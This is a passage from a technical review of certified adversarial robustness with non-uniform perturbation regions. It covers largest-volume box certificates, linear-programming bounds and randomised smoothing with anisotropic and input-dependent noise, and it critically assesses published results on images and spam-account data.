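On the WideResNet, holding the important pixels fixed during training lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 by nine points and raised clean accuracy by 2.2 points. The ResNet-18 results seem to contradict this, but their uniform baseline is weak. Robey and colleagues' uniformly trained ResNet-18, at its best checkpoint, had higher clean and robust accuracy than any of the three ResNet-18 networks in the table. On CIFAR-100, holding the important pixels fixed again raised clean accuracy, by 5.0 and 6.5 points on the two networks, and lowered robust accuracy at 8/255, by 3.0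 and 4.2 points.

Robust accuracy also depends on how the pixels are chosen. On photographs of birds, Redgrave and Czajka tried gradient-based maps and human-made outlines of the birds. With a DenseNet-121, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 1.69% with the gradient-based maps, 6.70% with the outlines and 5.68% with uniform training. The gradient-based maps often included background details, such as a hummingbird feeder, which the network could then rely on.

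Redgrave and Czajka argue that weakness at 8/255 matters less than weakness at smaller limits because people can see the larger changes. They showed 330 volunteers original and perturbed bird photographs. The volunteers recognised more than 80% of the images perturbed at 8/255 as altered but missed most of those perturbed at 1/255. This is a reasonable argument for accepting the trade-off when someone looks at the images, but not when an automated filter processes them. It also does not apply to malware or credit records, where the size of a change is a poor guide to whether anyone would notice it.

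## Proving robustness inside a non-uniform region

The evidence for non-uniform training comes from attacks, so a stronger attack could overturn it. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in a stated region changes the prediction. It gives a lower bound on the robustness radius, while a successful attack gives an upper bound. On a test set, if an attack fails on 60% of the inputs at a given budget and a certificate covers 35%, robust accuracy at that budget is between 35% and 60%. Neither a failed attack nor a failed attempt at certification proves whether an input is robust.

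Integer programming can close the gap for small networks. The methods below accept looser bounds in return for speed.

### The box with the largest volume

Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, treat the limit on each feature as an unknown. Around a given input, they look for the largest box in which the prediction provably stays the same:

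minimise −(log ε₁ + … + log ε_d) over the limits, subject to the lowest possible score of the true class exceeding the highest possible score of every other class.

Minimising this sum maximises the product of the limits, and therefore the volume of the box.

In the linear example, with a margin of 1 and weights of (2, −1, 0.5), the constraint is 2ε₁ + ε₂ + 0.5ε₃ ≤ 1. The product of the three limits is largest when each feature uses a third of the margin, which gives limits of 0.167, 0.333 and 0.667. Their geometric mean is 0.333, compared with 0.286 for the largest uniform box, so the volume is 59% greater. But the non-uniform box does not contain the uniform one, because its limit on the first feature is smaller.

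For a neural network, the lowest and highest scores in the constraint have to come from bounds. Liu and colleagues combine two ways of computing them. The simpler one carries an interval for each unit from layer to layer. The other encloses each ReLU unit between two parallel lines. If the unit's input a lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output lies between

ka and ka − kl, where k = u/(u − l).

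For an input between −2 and 2, these lines are 0.5a and 0.5a + 1. Because these bounds are linear, the network's weights can cancel across layers. Suppose one hidden unit receives x₁ − x₂, another receives x₂ − x₁, and the output adds the two. If the features start equal and each can change by 1, either unit can reach 2, but not both at once. Intervals give a maximum output of 4, while the lines give the correct value of 2. Intervals give tighter bounds in some small networks because they apply the ReLU exactly, so the method keeps the tighter of the two bounds at each layer.

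A binary search can find the single limit of a uniform box, but a non-uniform box around an image has hundreds or thousands of limits, so the search needs gradients to guide it. The bounds are differentiable in the limits almost everywhere, so backpropagation can compute the rate at which increasing each limit weakens the guarantee. An augmented Lagrangian method then enlarges the box while penalising violations of the constraint. Finally, the program shrinks every limit by 1% at a time until the constraint holds, which keeps the proof valid even if a poor search produces a small box.

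The table gives the average geometric mean of the limits on test images, with pixel values between −1 and 1. Adversarial training used PGD with a limit of 0.1.

| Data and training | Uniform box | Non-uniform box | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 0.0309 | 0.0350 | 1.13 |
| Digits, adversarial | 0.0507 | 0.1404 | 2.77 |
| Clothing, ordinary | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 1.05 |
| Clothing, adversarial | 0.0208 | 0.0306 | 1.47 |
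| House numbers, ordinary | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 3.27 |
| House numbers, adversarial | 0.0054 | 0.0281 | 5.20 |

Ratios of actual volume would be enormous, because a digit has 784 pixels and 1.13 to the power 784 is more than 10⁴⁰. The geometric mean is easier to interpret, but a few very large limits can still raise it. On one digit, the adversarially trained network tolerated changes of up to 0.4 in some pixels, four times the training limit. Liu and colleagues infer that such networks ignore many pixels.

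The limits also had similar proportions across images. On the digit networks in the table, the average cosine similarity between the limits for two images was 0.977 after ordinary training and 0.996 after adversarial training, compared with about 0.75 for random positive vectors. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest using these proportions to measure how robust each feature is.

That measure describes the model without accounting for the attacker's limits. In the linear example, an attacker limited to changes of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 can lower the margin by only 0.9, so the model is safe from that attacker. The largest box does not show this, because it allows the first feature to change by only 0.167. A defender who already knows the attacker's limits should compute the bounds for them directly instead of searching for the largest box.

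### Linear-programming bounds for a chosen region

Erdemir and colleagues start from a region the defender has chosen, ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε. They adapt a method by Wong and Kolter that replaces each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative with a triangle, the smallest convex region containing its graph. Finding the lowest score difference between the true class and a rival then becomes a linear programme, apart from the norm limit on the input. Any permitted solution of its dual, a companion maximisation problem, gives a lower bound on that difference. The method certifies the input if this bound is positive for every rival.

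Computing a dual solution resembles backpropagation. A vector starts at the output and passes back through the weights. Units that are always off block it, units that are always on let it through, and undecided units scale its positive part by u/(u − l). It reaches the input as a vector ν, and under a uniform limit the bound contains the terms

−ν·x − ε‖ν‖\*.

The second term is the largest reduction a perturbation can cause. When the constraint includes Ω, Erdemir and colleagues replace this term with ε‖Ω⁻¹ν‖\*. The activation bounds l and u need the same change, since they also depend on which inputs are allowed. For a linear model, the result is the margin minus the largest reduction the attacker can cause.

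Ω⁻¹ should be transposed here, as it should be in Erdemir and colleagues' formula for the attack, unless Ω is symmetric. The error matters more here because a certificate that underestimates what an attacker can do can declare an input robust when it has an adversarial example.

They tested the method on 1,000 spam accounts with ε = 0.3 throughout. The table gives the share of accounts certified.

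| Region | Uniformly trained model | Covariance-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 34.7% | 43.0% |
| Weighted by Shapley values | 72.6% | 74.7% |
| Weighted by correlation with the label | 76.8% | 78.4% |
| Covariance of all the data | 80.2% | 81.3% |
| Covariance of legitimate accounts | 80.2% | 81.3% |

The rise from 34.7% to 80.2% was measured on a single model, so it reflects a change in the region examined rather than in the model's robustness. Erdemir and colleagues interpret the higher rates as evidence of tighter bounds, but a smaller region would also raise the rates, and they do not report having matched the regions' sizes for this test.

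The region built from the full covariance matrix is probably smaller than the uniform one. Erdemir and colleagues standardised the features to a variance of 1, and for such data its volume cannot exceed the uniform region's at the same ε. With two features and a correlation of 0.8, it has 60% of the uniform region's area. With 31 features, many of them related, the difference could be far larger.

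The importance-weighted results are harder to explain. In the training method, Erdemir and colleagues divide the weights by their ℓ2 norm, so no diagonal entry of Ω exceeds 1. The weighted region then contains the whole uniform region, and any certificate for the weighted region also holds for the uniform one. The uniform rate should therefore be at least as high as the weighted rate, but it is 34.7% and the weighted rate is 76.8%. Either the certification test used a different scaling, or the results contain an error.

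Comparisons within a row avoid this problem because both models are evaluated on the same region. Covariance-based training raises the certified share by 8.2 points in the uniform region, but by only 1.1 points in the covariance regions it was designed for.

### Smoothing with unequal noise

Bounds propagated through every layer become loose for large networks. Randomised smoothing instead needs only the network's predictions. It runs the network on many copies of the input, each with separate Gaussian noise added, and returns the class predicted most often. The robustness guarantee applies to this smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

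Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in every feature and the leading class has a probability p above 1/2. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

σΦ⁻¹(p)

changes the smoothed prediction. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to the matching point of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. At σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64. In practice, a program estimates p from 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies and uses a cautious lower estimate, which typically leaves a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong.

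Unequal noise requires only a change of units. Write the noise as Aη, where η has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and A is an invertible matrix. The covariance of the noise is then Σ = AAᵀ. Measure inputs in the units A⁻¹x, and let the classifier convert them back before it makes a prediction. In these units the noise is equal in all directions and the perturbation is A⁻¹δ. The standard result therefore applies with σ = 1, and the prediction stays the same whenever

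√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) < Φ⁻¹(p).

With independent noise of 0.5 on one feature and 0.25 on another, and p = 0.9, the certificate covers a change of up to 0.64 in the first feature alone or up to 0.32 in the second alone. A feature that the attacker cannot change needs no noise, and the certificate then covers changes to the others.

Erdemir and colleagues derive a different radius for two-class problems, replacing Φ⁻¹(p) with the p-quantile minus the median of the chi distribution with d degrees of freedom. The chi distribution describes the length of the whole noise vector, but their proof needs only the component along the perturbation, which has a standard normal distribution. Because the chi distribution is narrower, this mistake makes the radius too small, so the guarantee still holds. For 31 features and p = 0.9, their radius is about 0.93 instead of 1.28. As the number of features grows, it approaches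 71% of the correct value.

On the spam data, smoothing with equal noise certified 51.0% of accounts for the uniformly trained model, and smoothing with noise that followed the covariance of legitimate accounts certified 66.5%. For the covariance-trained model, the shares were 61.8% and 90.1%. Here Erdemir and colleagues report the same average distortion, 2.8, for all the certificates, which makes the comparison better than one based on a shared ε, though still imperfect.

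An ellipsoid fits poorly when each feature has its own limit, because it has to reach the corners of the box formed by those limits. If the noise on each feature is proportional to its limit, the standard deviation must be at least √d/Φ⁻¹(p) times the limit, where d is the number of features. That is 4.3 times the limit for 31 features and p = 0.9, and about 18 times for a CIFAR-10 image even with p = 0.999.

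### Noise that varies with the input

*ANCER* chooses separate noise levels for each input. It maximises the volume of the certified ellipsoid while requiring the ellipsoid to contain the largest ball that equal noise can certify. In practice it solves a relaxed version of this problem with 100 gradient steps. The table shows the share of images it certified at a given ℓ2 radius, using networks trained with ordinary Gaussian noise. For ANCER, the radius is that of the largest ball inside the ellipsoid.

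| Data and radius | Fixed equal noise | Equal noise chosen per image | ANCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 51% | 62% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 27% | 39% | 53% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 41% | 46% | 62% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 19% | 24% | 42% |

ANCER's gain over fixed noise depended on the network. On CIFAR-10 networks trained with MACER, a method that enlarges certified radii, ANCER certified 34% at a radius of 1.0, compared with 37% for fixed noise.

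Choosing noise per image creates a gap in the proof. The smoothing theorem compares predictions at x and x + δ under the same noise, but a deployed model receives only x + δ and would choose its noise from that. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) shows how little the noise level can vary between points if a certificate is to account for the variation. For a CIFAR-10 image with p = 0.999, no such certificate is possible if the level at x + δ is below 95.3% of the level at x, however close the points are. For ImageNet, the threshold is 99.4%. The thresholds are this high because, in thousands of dimensions, almost all noise vectors at a given level have nearly the same length, so a worst-case classifier could distinguish two levels by length and give a different answer for each.

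ANCER avoids the gap by storing each region it certifies, along with the noise used there, and reusing that noise for any later input that falls inside the region. The stored set grows with use, each prediction requires a search through it, and predictions can depend on the order in which inputs arrive. ANCER's developers recommend it for offline uses.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, removed the need for the memory. They proved that the noise level can vary between inputs if it is constant throughout the certified ball. One smoothed classifier chooses the noise level from a short list and certifies that choice within a radius R₁. A second uses that level to classify the image and certifies the label within R₂. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the two certificates' error probabilities are added together. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds,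 compared with 14.1 seconds for standard smoothing.

On CIFAR-10, the new method certified 45.3% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 39.2% for the best earlier method with varying noise. But fixed noise of 0.5 certified more than the new method at that radius (49.5%) and at 1.25 (19.5% to 17.8%). The new method's advantage over fixed noise appears at larger radii. At 1.75, it certified 8.8%, while fixed noise of 1.0 certified 7.3% and fixed noise of 0.5 certified nothing. The noise is still equal across features, so the certified regions are balls. The argument would also work with a list of covariance matrices, as long as the choice of matrix stays constant across the region.

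The largest reported gains are less well supported. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, certified 65% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 2.25, compared with 23% for the best of the earlier methods they list. A small network takes each image as input and outputs the noise levels and an offset for the pixels. The proof holds these fixed at the values computed from the clean image, but a deployed model that receives x + δ would compute different ones, so the certificate does not cover it.

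The offset makes this gap matter in practice, because the small network could recognise the object and add a pattern that makes the noisy copies easy to classify. The certified radius would then be large even if a slight change to the image made the network add the wrong pattern. Hong and colleagues observe that the network does produce large offsets, which they say compensate for the high noise. They also tested noise learned once for the whole dataset, which does not have this gap. It improved certified radii only modestly but enlarged the volumes considerably.

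In November 2026, *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* proposed ellipsoids based on the covariance of an input's nearest neighbours in the data. Its convergence theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, the estimated ellipsoid approaches the one given by the data's local shape. The estimate is noisy when it uses few neighbours, and using many blurs the curvature of the data. The theorem concerns the shape of the region, so it does not by itself establish whether the noise may change within that region.

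A defender can avoid the problem if the limit is ‖Ωδ‖₂ ≤ ε for every input. Adding noise with a covariance proportional to (ΩᵀΩ)⁻¹ then gives certified regions of exactly that shape. Because the noise distribution is the same for every input, the standard proof applies without a memory or a second classifier.
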